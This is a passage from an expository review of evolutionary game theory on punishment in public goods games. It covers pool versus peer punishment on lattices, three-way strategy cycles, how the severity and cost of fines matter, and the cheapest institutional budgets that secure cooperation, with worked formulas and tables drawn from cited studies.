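Because players copy their neighbours, people with the same strategy end up side by side, and cooperators mostly benefit one another. If r = 2, a defector in a well-mixed population earns 0.6 more per game than a cooperator, or 3 more over five games. On a lattice where a straight border separates cooperators from defectors, the five groups of a cooperator at the border contain 18 contributions in total, so the cooperator earns 18 × 2/5 − 5 = 2.2. The groups of the defector opposite contain only 7 contributions, so the defector earns 7 × 2/5 = 2.8. Clustering has reduced the advantage of defecting from 3 to 0.6.

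If the contributors are pool punishers and one punisher is enough to fine the defectors in a group, the defector at the border pays fines in four of the five games. A punisher there earns 2.2 − 5γ and the defector earns 2.8 − 4β, so the punishers advance if 4β exceeds 0.6 + 5γ. With a fee γ of 0.01, a fine β of 0.17 would be enough.

Real borders are irregular, and a defector with contributors on several sides earns more, so the fine has to be higher than this. Without fines, the same calculation would have cooperators advancing whenever r is above 2.27. But Perc reports that in simulations they survive only when r is above 3.74, which is well below the 5 they need in a large well-mixed population.

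Clustering makes it easier for punishment to start. On a lattice, a punisher competes only with neighbours, not with distant defectors who escape the fines, and each neighbour shares two games with the punisher. A compact block of pool punishers can therefore take over a population of defectors if it is large enough.

Clustering can also protect punishers from cooperators. *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) shows how this works for peer punishment. Cooperators and peer punishers form separate clusters surrounded by defectors, and the punishers resist invasion better. Defectors replace the cooperators, and punishers then replace those defectors, so cooperators disappear without losing to punishers directly.

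Defectors therefore help peer punishers here. If a high fine eliminates defectors early, cooperators and peer punishers earn the same, and only random drift changes their numbers. Peer punishers are usually in the majority by then and eventually win, but extremely slowly. Rare exploration speeds this up by supplying new defectors. Helbing and colleagues also found that punishers could displace cooperators in groups of up to 25, but they expect full defection once groups are so large that everyone interacts with everyone else.

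Pool punishers benefit less from separation. They pay the fee even deep inside their own clusters, so a cooperator there earns more than the punishers nearby.

### What a rising fine does to pool punishers

In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011) started simulations with equal numbers of cooperators, defectors and pool punishers at random positions. A defector pays a fine of β in every group that contains a pool punisher, and additional punishers don't increase the fine. Cooperators pay no second-order fines.

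With r = 2 and a fee of 0.01, defectors take over if the fine is very low. At a somewhat higher fine, pool punishers survive in compact clusters among the defectors, while cooperators die out. As the fine increases further, the punishers' share grows until only they remain. At still higher fines, all three strategies coexist, displacing one another across the lattice in a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

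The cycle appears because a high fine protects cooperators as well as punishers. At lower fines, where only punishers survive, defectors eliminate the cooperators before the punishers eliminate the defectors. A higher fine weakens the defectors enough for some cooperators to survive. These cooperators spread into the punishers' clusters because they avoid the fee. Defectors then invade the areas that have lost their punishers, and punishers from elsewhere drive them out again.

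Even the state with only punishers lasts only if players don't explore. With a fee of 0.01, a cooperator among punishers earns 0.05 more over five games than each punisher does. A punisher would copy this cooperator with probability 0.525, and the cooperator would copy a punisher with probability 0.475. The difference is small, but if new cooperators kept appearing, they would gradually replace the punishers.

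The cycles also occur when the public good is larger. At r = 3.8, cooperators can survive without punishment, but about two thirds of the population defects. Pool punishers reduce defection most at intermediate fines, if the fee is low. At higher fines, cooperators return and the cycles begin. Under peer punishment, by contrast, a high enough fine always eliminates defectors.

At r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, the outcome can depend on chance. When the fine is just below 1.30, the population ends up all defectors or all punishers, depending on whether punishers or cooperators die out first. When the fine is just above 1.30, all three strategies survive, but almost everyone defects.

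### Why a harsher fine leaves fewer punishers

Once the cycle has begun, raising the fine further reduces the share of pool punishers. A simple model of three competing strategies explains this. Let P, D and C be the shares of pool punishers, defectors and cooperators. When two different players meet, punishers replace defectors at rate u, defectors replace cooperators at rate v, and cooperators replace punishers at rate w. Then

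dP/dt = P(uD − wC),

dD/dt = D(vC − uP),

dC/dt = C(wP − vD).

All three shares stay constant when P, D and C are in the proportions v : w : u. The share of punishers is therefore v/(u + v + w), which falls as u rises. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If punishers then replace defectors twice as fast, the shares become 25% punishers, 25% defectors and 50% cooperators. Cooperators gain because they replace punishers and now face fewer defectors.

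A higher fine raises u. It can also lower v, because defectors who pay fines to nearby punishers are less successful against cooperators. Both changes reduce the punishers' share, but contributions need not fall. In the example, the share of people who contribute rises from 67% to 75%. Contributions do fall at the lower fine where the cycle starts, because defectors return to a population that had none.

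Biologists call this pattern the survival of the weakest. Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019) study the same equations for three species in *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations* and find that the equations closely predict average shares on a lattice of a million sites. The reasoning also applies in reverse. Szolnoki and colleagues find that a higher fee can increase the share of pool punishers, because less effective punishment leaves fewer cooperators.

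The same effect appears when taxes pay for punishment. In *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023), everyone pays a tax, which the punishers in each group share. When the tax is low and the fine high, reducing r first eliminates cooperation and then brings it back. A lower r helps defectors against cooperators, which leaves fewer cooperators to exploit the punishers. If the tax is high enough to cover the cost of punishing, contributors who punish can take over almost regardless of r. Non-punishers can't avoid the tax, so they have little to gain from leaving punishment to others.

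Another solution is to punish only when needed. *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (2012) compares steady punishment, which leads to cycles, with adaptive punishment, which prevents them. With adaptive punishment, punishers emerge along the borders with defectors. A fund with a fixed fee can't adapt this way because its members pay the same whether or not defectors are nearby.

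### Why small simulations can pick the wrong winner

These results depend on the size of the lattice. Szolnoki and colleagues simulated a lattice of 390 by 390 sites, or about 152,000 players, with r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79. From a random start, pool punishers took over completely within 1,000 rounds. But when each strategy started in its own compact areas, the same lattice settled into the three-way cycle.

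Szolnoki and colleagues tested which outcome was more stable by putting the two side by side. The cycle took over the area that contained only punishers. It needs time and space to form, and on a small lattice one of the strategies can die out first. For these parameter values, a random start gives a reliable answer only if each side of the lattice is longer than 1,500 sites, which means more than two million players. They therefore recommend letting each possible outcome develop in its own area and then testing which one invades the others.

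A win for the pool punishers is the wrong result only for a very large population. A real community may have a few hundred members, so the early swings that decide small simulations could also decide which strategies survive there. A stable cycle on a huge lattice is a poor guide to such a community, unless new people keep bringing back strategies that have died out.

Links between distant people can also end the cycle. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of rock-paper-scissors games, reports that enough permanent long-range links make the strategies' shares swing so widely that only one strategy survives. Temporary long-range links do not have this effect.

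### When the fund can pay for its fines

Perc checks whether the fees cover the cost of the fines, which was not done for any of the lattice models above. In Perc's model, a single institution covers the whole lattice and fines every defector β and every cooperator αβ, whether or not there are punishers nearby. Punishers displace cooperators in this model only if αβ exceeds the fee γ.

With r = 4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch happens at a fine of 2. At 1.99, cooperators drive out the punishers and share the lattice with defectors, while at 2.01 punishers drive out the cooperators. The two simulations look the same after 100 rounds but differ completely after 10,000. The switch is abrupt because cooperators and punishers get the same benefits at any given site and differ only in whether they pay αβ or γ. The strategy with the smaller payment wins everywhere, so the two never coexist for long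 and no cycle develops.

The fund's balance per player is

γP − β(αC + D).

This assumes that it costs the fund β to impose a fine of β. If there are no cooperators, P = 1 − D, and the fund is solvent as long as defectors are at most γ/(γ + β) of the population. Punishers can displace cooperators only if β is greater than γ/α, so this limit is always below α/(1 + α), which is 50% if cooperators pay the same fine as defectors and 33% if they pay half as much. In Perc's simulations, too, the fund can remain solvent with up to half the lattice defecting.

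The fund is never solvent while cooperators survive, and Perc concludes that second-order free riders threaten punishment more than defectors do. But in this model, cooperators survive only where punishers have died out, so the fund has no income. A model in which cooperators and punishers could coexist might allow a solvent fund with some cooperators.

The simulated institution also continues to impose fines when it runs out of money, so its solvency has no effect on the results. Perc suggests that loans or lobbying might cover the deficit. Without them, fines would have to fall, and defectors could spread further. This risk is greatest when both the fine and r are fairly small, since many defectors then remain even after the cooperators have gone.

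### How large the fine must be on a network

Simulations can test only particular values. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derive formulas for very large networks in which every player has the same number of neighbours. If each player forms a group of n with n − 1 neighbours, full defection is unstable under pool punishment when

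β > (n/2) · [c(1 − r/n) + γ].

The term in square brackets is what a pool punisher loses per game by contributing and paying the fee. Each player takes part in n games, and two neighbours share two of them. The condition therefore holds when the fines a punisher causes for a neighbouring defector, 2β, exceed the punisher's total loss over n games.

Under peer punishment, γ is the cost of punishing one defector, and every punisher in a group takes β from each defector. The condition becomes

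β > (n/3) · [c(1 − r/n) + (n − 1)γ] − γ.

Suppose r = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.7, and everyone has four neighbours, so n = 5. Pool punishers need a fine above 2.5 × (0.4 + 0.7) = 2.75. Peer punishers need a fine above (5/3) × (0.4 + 2.8) − 0.7, or about 4.63. In a well-mixed population, full defection remains stable under either system, however large the fine.

The threshold is higher for peers mainly because a lone peer punisher among four defectors pays 2.8 per game, while a pool punisher pays 0.7. If punishing all four defectors cost a peer punisher 0.7 in total, or 0.175 per defector, the threshold for peers would be only 1.66. The comparison therefore depends on the cost of punishing several people at once.

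The two systems also differ above their thresholds. Peer punishment eliminates defectors and leaves a mixture of cooperators and peer punishers. Pool punishment leads to the three-way cycle because cooperators can still invade the punishers and defectors can still invade the cooperators. A fine above 2.75 therefore prevents defectors from taking over permanently but does not produce full cooperation.

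Below the threshold, a network can make matters worse. Without cooperators, pool punishers can spread only if they exceed a certain share of the population. Wang and colleagues' formulas give the following shares for the same example.

| Fine | Pool punishers needed, well-mixed | Pool punishers needed, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 2.75 | 12% | 0% |

The network helps pool punishers only if the fine is above about 1.47. Defectors form clusters too, and those surrounded by other defectors may belong to groups without a punisher, where they avoid the fine. When the fine is low, too many defectors avoid it for punishers to succeed. If cooperators were also present, they would undo the punishers' success at fines below 2.75, and the population would end in full defection.

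The formulas assume weak selection, meaning that payoffs barely affect whom people copy (s is close to 0). The usual justification is that many things besides one game influence people's behaviour. Under weak selection, players copy their neighbours almost at random, so clusters form by chance and differences in earnings do not change their shape. The method also assumes that a player's neighbours are not neighbours of one another.

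Weak selection removes some of the benefits of clustering. Without punishment, cooperators in groups of five need r above 5, as in a well-mixed population, while in simulations with stronger imitation they need r above 3.74. For r = 2 and a fee of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold fine of 1.75, but Szolnoki and colleagues found the three-way cycle at a fine of 0.79. The formulas correctly predict cycles under pool punishment, but they can greatly overestimate the fine needed when people respond strongly to differences in income.

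### When pool and peer punishers share a lattice

Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó put pool and peer punishers on the same lattice, without second-order fines, in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*. As before, each defector in a group is fined β if the group has at least one pool punisher, while the fines from peer punishers add up.

Pool punishers die out if both types of punisher impose the same fine, β, and a peer punisher pays as much to punish one defector as a pool punisher pays in fees for a whole game. Peer punishers in a cluster can combine their fines against a defector at the border, and they pay nothing where there are no defectors.

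Peer punishers still do not always win. With r = 2 and a punishment cost of 0.8, they advance against defectors in a direct contest if the fine exceeds about 1. But punishing lowers their payoffs so much at the border with defectors that cooperators, who neither punish nor are fined, can spread along it in a thin layer. The cooperators then drift into the punishers' territory and leave parts of it open to defectors. As a result, defectors usually win at fines up to 1.48, at least on smaller lattices. All three strategies coexist between 1.48 and 2.10, and peer punishers take over only above 2.10.

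Pool punishers do better when peer punishment is weaker. In a second version of the model, peer punishers pay a quarter as much per defector and impose a quarter of the fine. With r = 3.8 and a very low cost of γ = 0.005, pool punishers can displace both cooperators and peer punishers within a certain range of fines. In this range, clusters of the two kinds of punisher compete mainly through their success against defectors, and pool punishers have an advantage because they impose the full fine. At higher fines, fewer defectors separate the clusters, so the two kinds of punisher meet more often. Peer punishers win these direct contests because they don't pay a regular fee. If γ is above about 0.025, pool punishers can't survive at this value of r.

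At r = 2, adding peer punishers can end cooperation that pool punishers would otherwise partly sustain in a three-way cycle with cooperators and defectors. With γ = 0.1 and a fine just below 0.98, a large enough block of pool punishers can invade defectors. But peer punishers and cooperators both earn more than pool punishers inside that block, so either can replace them. Neither can then hold off the defectors, because cooperators do not punish and the peer punishers' fines are too small, so everyone ends up defecting. Once the fine exceeds 0.98, peer punishers can defeat defectors on their own and take over the lattice.

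## When harsher punishment stops helping

On a lattice, a higher fine can bring defectors back by setting off a three-way cycle. Harsh punishment can also fail for reasons unrelated to spatial structure. Some of the evidence concerns punishment by institutions and some concerns punishment by peers, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

| Why a harsher fine may not help | Who punishes in the studies below |
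|---|---|
| A smaller fine already deters people | Peers in the experiments; the theory applies to both |
| Harsher fines cost the punishers more | Peers, but institutions have the same problem if upkeep rises with the fine |
| The fines of several punishers add up | Peers and institutions |
| Fines ignore how much people contribute | Peers |
| Fines fall on contributors or on honest mistakes | Institutions |

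### When a smaller fine is enough

An authority that catches every defector only needs a fine slightly above c. With c = 1, contributing is the better choice whether the fine is 1.1 or 5. If nobody made mistakes, nobody would pay either fine once everyone contributed.

Suppose that people who intend to contribute fail to do so 5% of the time, perhaps because they forget. The average player then loses 0.055 per game to fines if the fine is 1.1, and 0.25 if it is 5. In the others-only game with r = 3, the slips alone reduce average income from 2 to 1.9. The fines reduce it further, to about 1.85 with the smaller fine and 1.65 with the larger one. The larger fine increases the loss without preventing any slips.

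A fine well above the minimum can still help, because people differ in what a contribution costs them. A fine of 1.1 does not deter someone from free riding if contributing costs them 1.5. A larger fine also makes cooperation spread faster, as in the earlier examples.

Mistakes can also persist. In the replicator-mutator equation, someone who switches to defection at random keeps defecting until they copy a cooperator or happen to switch back. With a switching rate of μ = 0.1, 29% of the population defects in the long run at a fine of 1.1, compared with 1.2% at a fine of 5. Players lose an average of 0.32 to fines in the first case and 0.06 in the second, so they lose less under the harsher fine. Raising the fine above c therefore doesn't help with momentary slips, but it does reduce defection that would otherwise continue.

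### Mild and severe fines in the snowdrift game

*If Cooperation is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) tested two levels of peer punishment on students in groups of five. The students played a snowdrift game, named after the example of two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each driver would prefer the other to shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. A player facing a defector therefore does better by cooperating, unlike in a public goods game.

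Two cooperators earned 1 each, and two defectors earned nothing. If one player cooperated and the other defected, the cooperator earned 0.8 and the defector 1.2 when cooperation was cheap, or 0.2 and 1.8 when it was expensive. After each round, cooperators could pay 1 to punish. If at least one did, every defector in the group lost a fixed 2 in the mild treatment or 4 in the severe one.

When cooperating cost little, doubling the fine did not detectably change behaviour. About 78% of choices were cooperative under mild fines and 77% under severe ones, but average earnings fell from about 3.5 to 3.2 per round. Groups most often had three cooperators without punishment and four with either fine.

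Severe fines did help when cooperation was expensive. The most common number of cooperators was one without punishment, two with mild fines and three with severe fines. Under mild fines, 50% of players defected in two consecutive rounds, compared with 22% under severe fines. Mild fines reduced earnings from about 1.9 without punishment to 1.5, because they imposed costs without changing enough behaviour. Severe fines raised earnings.

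The payoffs alone could explain the pattern, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that small fines may work partly for psychological reasons. When cooperation cost little, a player whose four partners all cooperated could gain 0.8 by defecting, so the mild fine of 2 was more than enough. When cooperation cost more, the gain was 3.2, more than the mild fine but less than the severe one. The results therefore fit the rule that a fine has to exceed the gain from defecting. The experiment does not test whether severe fines cost punishers too much, because they paid 1 in both treatments.

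A much larger experiment on peer punishment also found that severity mattered little. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Each coin spent on punishment took between 1 and 4 coins from its target. They trained a statistical model to predict how well groups would do with punishment. The amount taken per coin was the least useful feature for prediction, and whether players could talk to each other was the most useful. Alsobay and colleagues caution that the weak result for severity could reflect overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its data. Participants also chose how much to punish, so they may have spent less when each coin took more from its target.

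### When severity costs the punishers more

In *Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010), severe punishment backfires in only one of the two models, although the title seems to be a general warning against it. The cost of punishing stays the same as the fine rises, so it does not explain why severity backfires.

Both models place peer punishers on a lattice in groups of five, with r = 3.8. A defector pays a quarter of the fine for each punisher among the other four members. In the first model the punishers also contribute to the public good, and a higher fine never reduces cooperation. If punishing costs 0.1, defectors disappear once the fine reaches about 0.33.

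In the second model, the punishers are defectors who fine other defectors while exploiting nearby cooperators. The cooperators benefit because fewer ordinary defectors surround them. If punishing costs 0.01, this alliance can keep ordinary defectors out at fines up to about 2.2. But punishing defectors also fine one another, so at higher fines they become too rare to protect the cooperators, and ordinary defectors return. Above a fine of about 3.9, the punishing defectors die out and the population looks the same as it would without punishment.

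In Perc and Szolnoki's *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, punishers lose a fixed fraction or multiple of the fine they impose, so harsher punishment lowers their own payoff more. Cooperators on a lattice begin without punishing. Whenever a defector converts one of them, the other cooperators in the affected groups raise their fines by one step. When defectors stop spreading, the fines gradually fall.

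When punishers bear the cost of severity, harsher punishment cannot always save cooperation. If punishing costs half as much as the fine, large enough steps in severity produce full cooperation even at r = 1, where the public good returns only what people put in. If the cost equals the fine, cooperators cannot survive when r is below 2.48, however large the steps. If the cost is twice the fine, they survive only above r = 3.74, the same limit as without punishment, though punishment still lowers the value of r needed to eliminate defectors from 5.49 to 3.99.

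Adaptive punishment does better than a constant fine. In one comparison, with r = 2.8 and a cost equal to the fine, adaptive punishers eliminated the defectors, while constant punishers lost to them even though there were no second-order free riders. Severity as well as adaptation contributes to this result, because constant punishers always impose a fine of one step, while adaptive punishers can go several steps higher during an invasion. They can be harsher when it matters because they don't bear the cost of that severity all the time.

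Institutions escape this problem only if heavier fines do not increase their costs. In the model of Ishikawa and Fontanari, the fine β and the upkeep fee γ are independent, so a larger fine makes the institution more secure. But heavier fines may lead to longer disputes and more attempts to evade payment. Suppose the fee is a fixed multiple of the fine, γ = kβ. The condition that keeps out second-order free riders was γζ < αβ, where ζ is the minimum share of payers. It now becomes

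kζ < α.

The condition no longer contains the fine, so raising the fine no longer helps against cooperators, who contribute but don't pay for the institution. In the earlier worked example, raising β from 3 to 7.5 reduced the starting share of pool punishers needed against cooperators from 50% to 20%. If the fee rises in proportion, the share stays at 50%, and each player in a population of pool punishers pays 0.75 for upkeep instead of 0.3.

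Harsher punishment can also drive people away when participation is voluntary. With the parameter values used by Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishers earn 1.3, compared with 1 for staying out, and the fine already deters defectors. If punishers doubled their fee to double the fine, they would earn 0.6 each and prefer to stay out.

### When fines add up

In many models, each punisher adds to the fine. If each adds 0.7, two punishers are enough to outweigh the 1 that a player saves by not contributing. In a group of 20, 19 punishers could raise the fine to 13.3, although a player in the others-only game would still save only 1.

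*Overpunishing is not necessary to fix cooperation in voluntary public goods games* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Papadopoulos, 2013) uses the term "overpunishment" for a penalty that grows with the number of punishers. Overpunishment is particularly wasteful among peers. If four peer punishers each spend 0.7 to take 0.7 from the same defector, the group loses 5.6 in total.

Dercole and colleagues model a voluntary game of peer punishment with cooperators, defectors, nonparticipants and punishers. They replace fines that add up with a fixed penalty per round and let the punishers share the cost. They find that punishment can still establish cooperation in much the same way.

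A fixed fine can even start to deter defection when punishers are rarer. Suppose one punisher in a group of five is enough to trigger a fine of 1.5. If punishers make up a share z of a large, well-mixed population, a defector expects to pay

1.5 · [1 − (1 − z)^4].

With the fixed fine, a defector's expected fine exceeds 1 once punishers make up 24% of the population, compared with 36% when separate fines of 0.7 add up. The fixed fine has a lower maximum, 1.5 instead of 2.8, but it deters defectors with fewer punishers because one in the group is enough to impose it. The drawback is that a lone punisher must be able to impose the whole fine and bear its full cost.

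The institution in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model also imposes a fixed fine and can still be stable, so institutions do not need overpunishment either.

### Strict and graduated fines

When people can contribute any amount, a punisher also has to decide how to treat those who contribute only a little. Suppose a full contribution costs 1. A strict rule might charge a fine of 1.5 to anyone who contributes less than half, and nothing to anyone else. A graduated rule might charge 1.5 times the missing fraction of a full contribution. Someone who contributes nothing pays 1.5 under either rule.

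Under the strict rule, someone who contributes 0.1 instead of nothing loses 0.1, because the fine stays the same. Under the graduated rule, the same contribution saves 0.15 in fines, so even a small increase leaves them better off. The strict rule makes it worthwhile to go straight from nothing to half, but gives nobody a reason to contribute more.

In *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, Shimao and Nakamaru (2013) simulate peer punishment among 2,500 players, who meet in groups of four and can make contributions of any size. Players initially neither contribute nor punish, but their contributions, the severity of their punishment and the contribution level below which they punish all evolve. With r = 3 and punished players losing ten times as much payoff as their punishers give up, graduated punishment produces more cooperation than strict punishment when players meet at random, but less when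 they interact with fixed neighbours.

Among neighbours, a higher threshold for avoiding punishment quickly forces people to contribute more, so contributions and thresholds rise together. Among strangers, a strict punisher often pays the full cost of punishing people they may never meet again. A graduated punisher spends less on punishing people who contribute nearly enough. But cooperation does not evolve in either setting if punishment hardly depends on contributions.

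These results depend on an unusual rule for how behaviour spreads. Players with low scores are more likely to die, and each one that dies is replaced by the offspring of a randomly chosen player. Harming a neighbour can therefore open up a site for the punisher's own offspring. Cooperation also does worse under this rule when the public good is more productive, because contributors help their rivals survive. The simulations are weak evidence about people who instead copy high earners.

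Field evidence on institutions also supports graduated fines. Shimao and Nakamaru cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that long-lasting institutions for managing shared resources tend to match penalties to the seriousness and context of an offence. Many legal systems also punish repeat offenders more heavily, which keeps the penalty for an occasional slip low. Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020), in *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, point out that institutions may be less able to impose strict sanctions that people consider disproportionate.

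### Fining the whole group

An institution may know that someone in a group broke a rule but not know who. In a Chinese nature reserve, for example, officials who detect illegal activity on a monitored parcel of land fine every household in the responsible group equally. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) models this practice in a whole-group game.

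The authority monitors a group with probability p, and if it finds at least one defector, every member pays d. A player can avoid this fine by contributing only if all the others contribute as well. If x is the share of cooperators in a large population, contributing therefore reduces a player's expected fine by only

p·d·x^(n−1).

With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, contributing must reduce a player's expected fine by more than 0.4. If the authority monitors half of all groups and sets the fine at 1, cooperation can spread only when at least 95% already cooperate. A fine of 10 lowers this tipping point to 53%. But no fine can convert a population of defectors, because the first person to contribute is still fined for everyone else's defection.

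Chen and colleagues also let group members punish defectors after the authority fines the whole group. In their main example, each cooperator does this half the time, paying 0.3 to take 1 from each defector. With a collective fine of 1, this lowers the tipping point from 95% to about 51%. Doubling the fine then lowers it only to 49%, while monitoring nearly all groups instead of half lowers it to 38%. Monitoring helps more because it triggers both the collective fine and peer punishment. Full defection remains stable in every case. They also find that groups of intermediate size are the least favourable to cooperation, whereas a field study had found them the most successful.

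Collective fines also make honest mistakes expensive. If each of five members fails to contribute by mistake 5% of the time, 23% of games have at least one offender. At the same fine and rate of monitoring, the average member therefore pays about four and a half times as much as under individual fines.

### Decision errors and rewards

Dong and colleagues examine how mistakes affect an institution with a fixed budget. Everyone pays an amount I in advance, and the institution spends the money on rewards for cooperators, fines for defectors or a mixture. At a low error rate (μ = 0.01), average income is highest with rewards when the budget is small or large, and with punishment or a mixture when it is in between. At μ = 0.1, rewards give the highest income at every budget. At high error rates, this result holds for groups of 3 to 10 players and for values of r from 1.6 to 3. It also holds if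 the institution sometimes rewards or fines the wrong person.

Dong and colleagues say punishment performs poorly because it no longer maintains high cooperation at smaller budgets and because the constant fines reduce the group's income. The table illustrates both effects, using their equation for groups of four with r = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.1. As in their simulations, payoffs have half their usual weight in imitation.

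| Budget per head, I | Cooperators, reward | Cooperators, punishment | Average income, reward | Average income, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 27% | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 76% | 94% | 0.76 | 0.22 |

With no institution, 16% would cooperate and average income would be 0.16. At the smaller budget, punishment produces less cooperation than rewards and leaves people worse off than they would be with no institution. At the larger budget, punishment produces more cooperation than rewards but less than a third as much income.

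The reason for this large difference is that rewards return the fees to the players, while punishment does not. Average income is

- (r − 1)cx − I(1 − x)^n under reward;
- (r − 1)cx − I − I(1 − x^n) under punishment.

Under reward, groups lose their fees only when nobody cooperates. Under punishment, every group loses its fees, and groups with at least one defector lose the same amount again in fines. At the larger budget, only about a fifth of groups contain a defector, so most groups pay the fees without anyone being punished.

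The case for rewards is therefore weaker if a punishment fund can return unused fees. If it shared them equally across the whole population, income under punishment would rise from 0.22 to 0.70, close to the 0.76 under reward. If it also shared out the fines it collected, income would reach 0.82. At the smaller budget, returning both would raise income under punishment only to about 0.08. Cooperation is low at that budget and most groups contain defectors, so the fund spends nearly all its money.

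## The cheapest punishment that secures cooperation

Punishment can secure cooperation and still be a bad bargain, because someone has to pay for the institution. Suppose that play is compulsory and everyone, including defectors, pays a fee equal to the budget per head, I. If everyone contributes, the institution has nobody to fine, but each player still earns only

(r − 1)c − I.

With r = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 1.8 at I = 0.2, 1 at I = 1 and 0 at I = 2. Players would also earn 0 if they all defected and there were no institution.

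The smallest budget that secures cooperation depends on the initial share of cooperators, x. In the others-only game, the budget must exceed c/(1 + x + … + x^(n−1)). The table gives this minimum for n = 5 and the income left if the budget never changes.

| Cooperators at the start | Smallest sufficient budget, I | Income once everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.10 |
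| 50% | 0.52 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Almost all | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Converting defectors can leave players better off even if the public good is less productive. With r = 1.5, full cooperation is worth 0.5 per player, so a permanent budget of 1 would leave everyone 0.5 worse off than universal defection. But the institution needs that budget only until people cooperate. If it then cuts the budget to just above 0.2, each player ends up almost 0.3 better off than under universal defection.

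### Cutting the budget once people cooperate

If an authority slowly raises its budget in a population of defectors, everyone keeps defecting until I passes 1, and then everyone starts to cooperate. If the authority then slowly lowers the budget, everyone keeps cooperating until I falls below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 1, the population may fully cooperate or fully defect at the same budget, depending on its history. Physicists call this hysteresis.

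Exploration narrows the range. The next table applies the replicator-mutator equation to the same game, with players switching strategy at random at rate μ.

| Rate of random switching, μ | Budget needed to establish cooperation | Lowest budget that maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Random switching lowers the cost of establishing cooperation but raises the cost of maintaining it. The authority can still cut its budget by nearly half at μ = 0.1.

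Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, found the same effect with peer punishment. They varied the multiplier r and kept the fine constant, but the two are related, because a higher r reduces what a defector saves and therefore the fine needed to deter defection. Each of their 1,024 simulated players inherited one probability of contributing and another of punishing. In groups of five, a punisher spent 0.05 to take 0.2 from each defector. If players punish with average probability p, cooperation pays when

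r > 5 − 4p.

Defectors rarely punish, so a population of defectors needs r to be close to 5 before cooperation is advantageous. If players punish 20% of the time, 4.2 is enough. When Hintze and Adami gradually lowered r, cooperation lasted until about 4.15, but when they gradually raised it, defection persisted well beyond that point. This lag also occurred without punishment, but it was much smaller.

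However, peer punishment is an unreliable way to exploit hysteresis. Once nearly everyone contributes, the willingness to punish drifts, as in earlier models. Hintze and Adami therefore expect periods of cooperation and defection to alternate when r is near the threshold. An institution can hold its budget steady, provided its members don't abolish the punishment fund when there is nobody to fine.

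The authority can also avoid the expensive first stage by starting with rewards and switching to fines, which requires a budget of only about 0.52, as an earlier section showed. It can then cut the budget further. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) found that such a policy establishes full cooperation, and restores it after a disturbance, at lower cost than rewards or fines alone. The result holds in both well-mixed and structured populations.

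### A budget that falls as cooperation spreads

Instead of making one cut, an authority could adjust its budget continuously. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, used optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system at the lowest cost, to find the best schedule. In their whole-group game, the authority wants to raise the share of cooperators from a given start to a given target, and it may take as long as it likes. It minimises

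J = ∫ (nI)²/2 dt,

while the population follows the replicator equation. The solution for punishment is

I = 2c(1 − r/n) · (1 − x)/(1 − x^n).

The budget that minimises the total cost of reaching the target is exactly twice the budget at which cooperators and defectors earn the same. If d is the defector's saving, c(1 − r/n), and G is 1 + x + … + x^(n−1), then a budget I gives an expected fine of IG. The share of cooperators, x, grows at a rate proportional to IG − d, while costs accumulate at a rate proportional to I². The cost of each further step towards the target is therefore proportional to I²/(IG − d), which is smallest when IG = 2d. A smaller budget costs more in total because the transition takes longer, and a larger one does because it raises spending by more than it shortens the transition.

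With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the authority should keep the expected fine at 0.8 throughout. This takes a budget of 0.41 per head when half the population cooperates, but only about 0.16 when almost everyone does. Wang and colleagues calculate that raising cooperation from 50% to 99% with these fines costs 7.79 in total. The best schedule of rewards moves the population along the same path but costs 68.57, because the authority has to reward more people as cooperation spreads.

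These totals depend on squaring the budget, which makes large budgets disproportionately expensive. Without the square, the gradual schedule is no longer optimal: it uses 12.8 per group over about 11.5 units of time, while a constant budget of 0.5 uses 8.6 over 3.4 units. If cost were proportional to the budget, the cheapest policy would be to spend the largest budget the authority could raise for as short a time as possible. A quick transition also reduces the income that players lose to defection, which J leaves out. The gradual schedule therefore suits an authority that finds large sums especially hard to raise.

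Punishment does not always cost less than reward. *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations* (2023) compares the two on networks. Under one of its copying rules, punishment is cheaper if the initial share of cooperators exceeds the share of defectors that the authority will tolerate at the end. For a target of 99% cooperation, punishment is therefore cheaper whenever more than 1% of the population cooperates at the start.

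### The cheapest fine in a finite population

A continuous schedule assumes that the population responds predictably. In a small population chance matters too, and Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, look for the cheapest constant fine under these conditions. An outside institution spends β to impose a fine of β on each defector. Exploration is rare, and the institution minimises the expected cost until one strategy takes over:

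E(β) = β Σ v_i (M − i),

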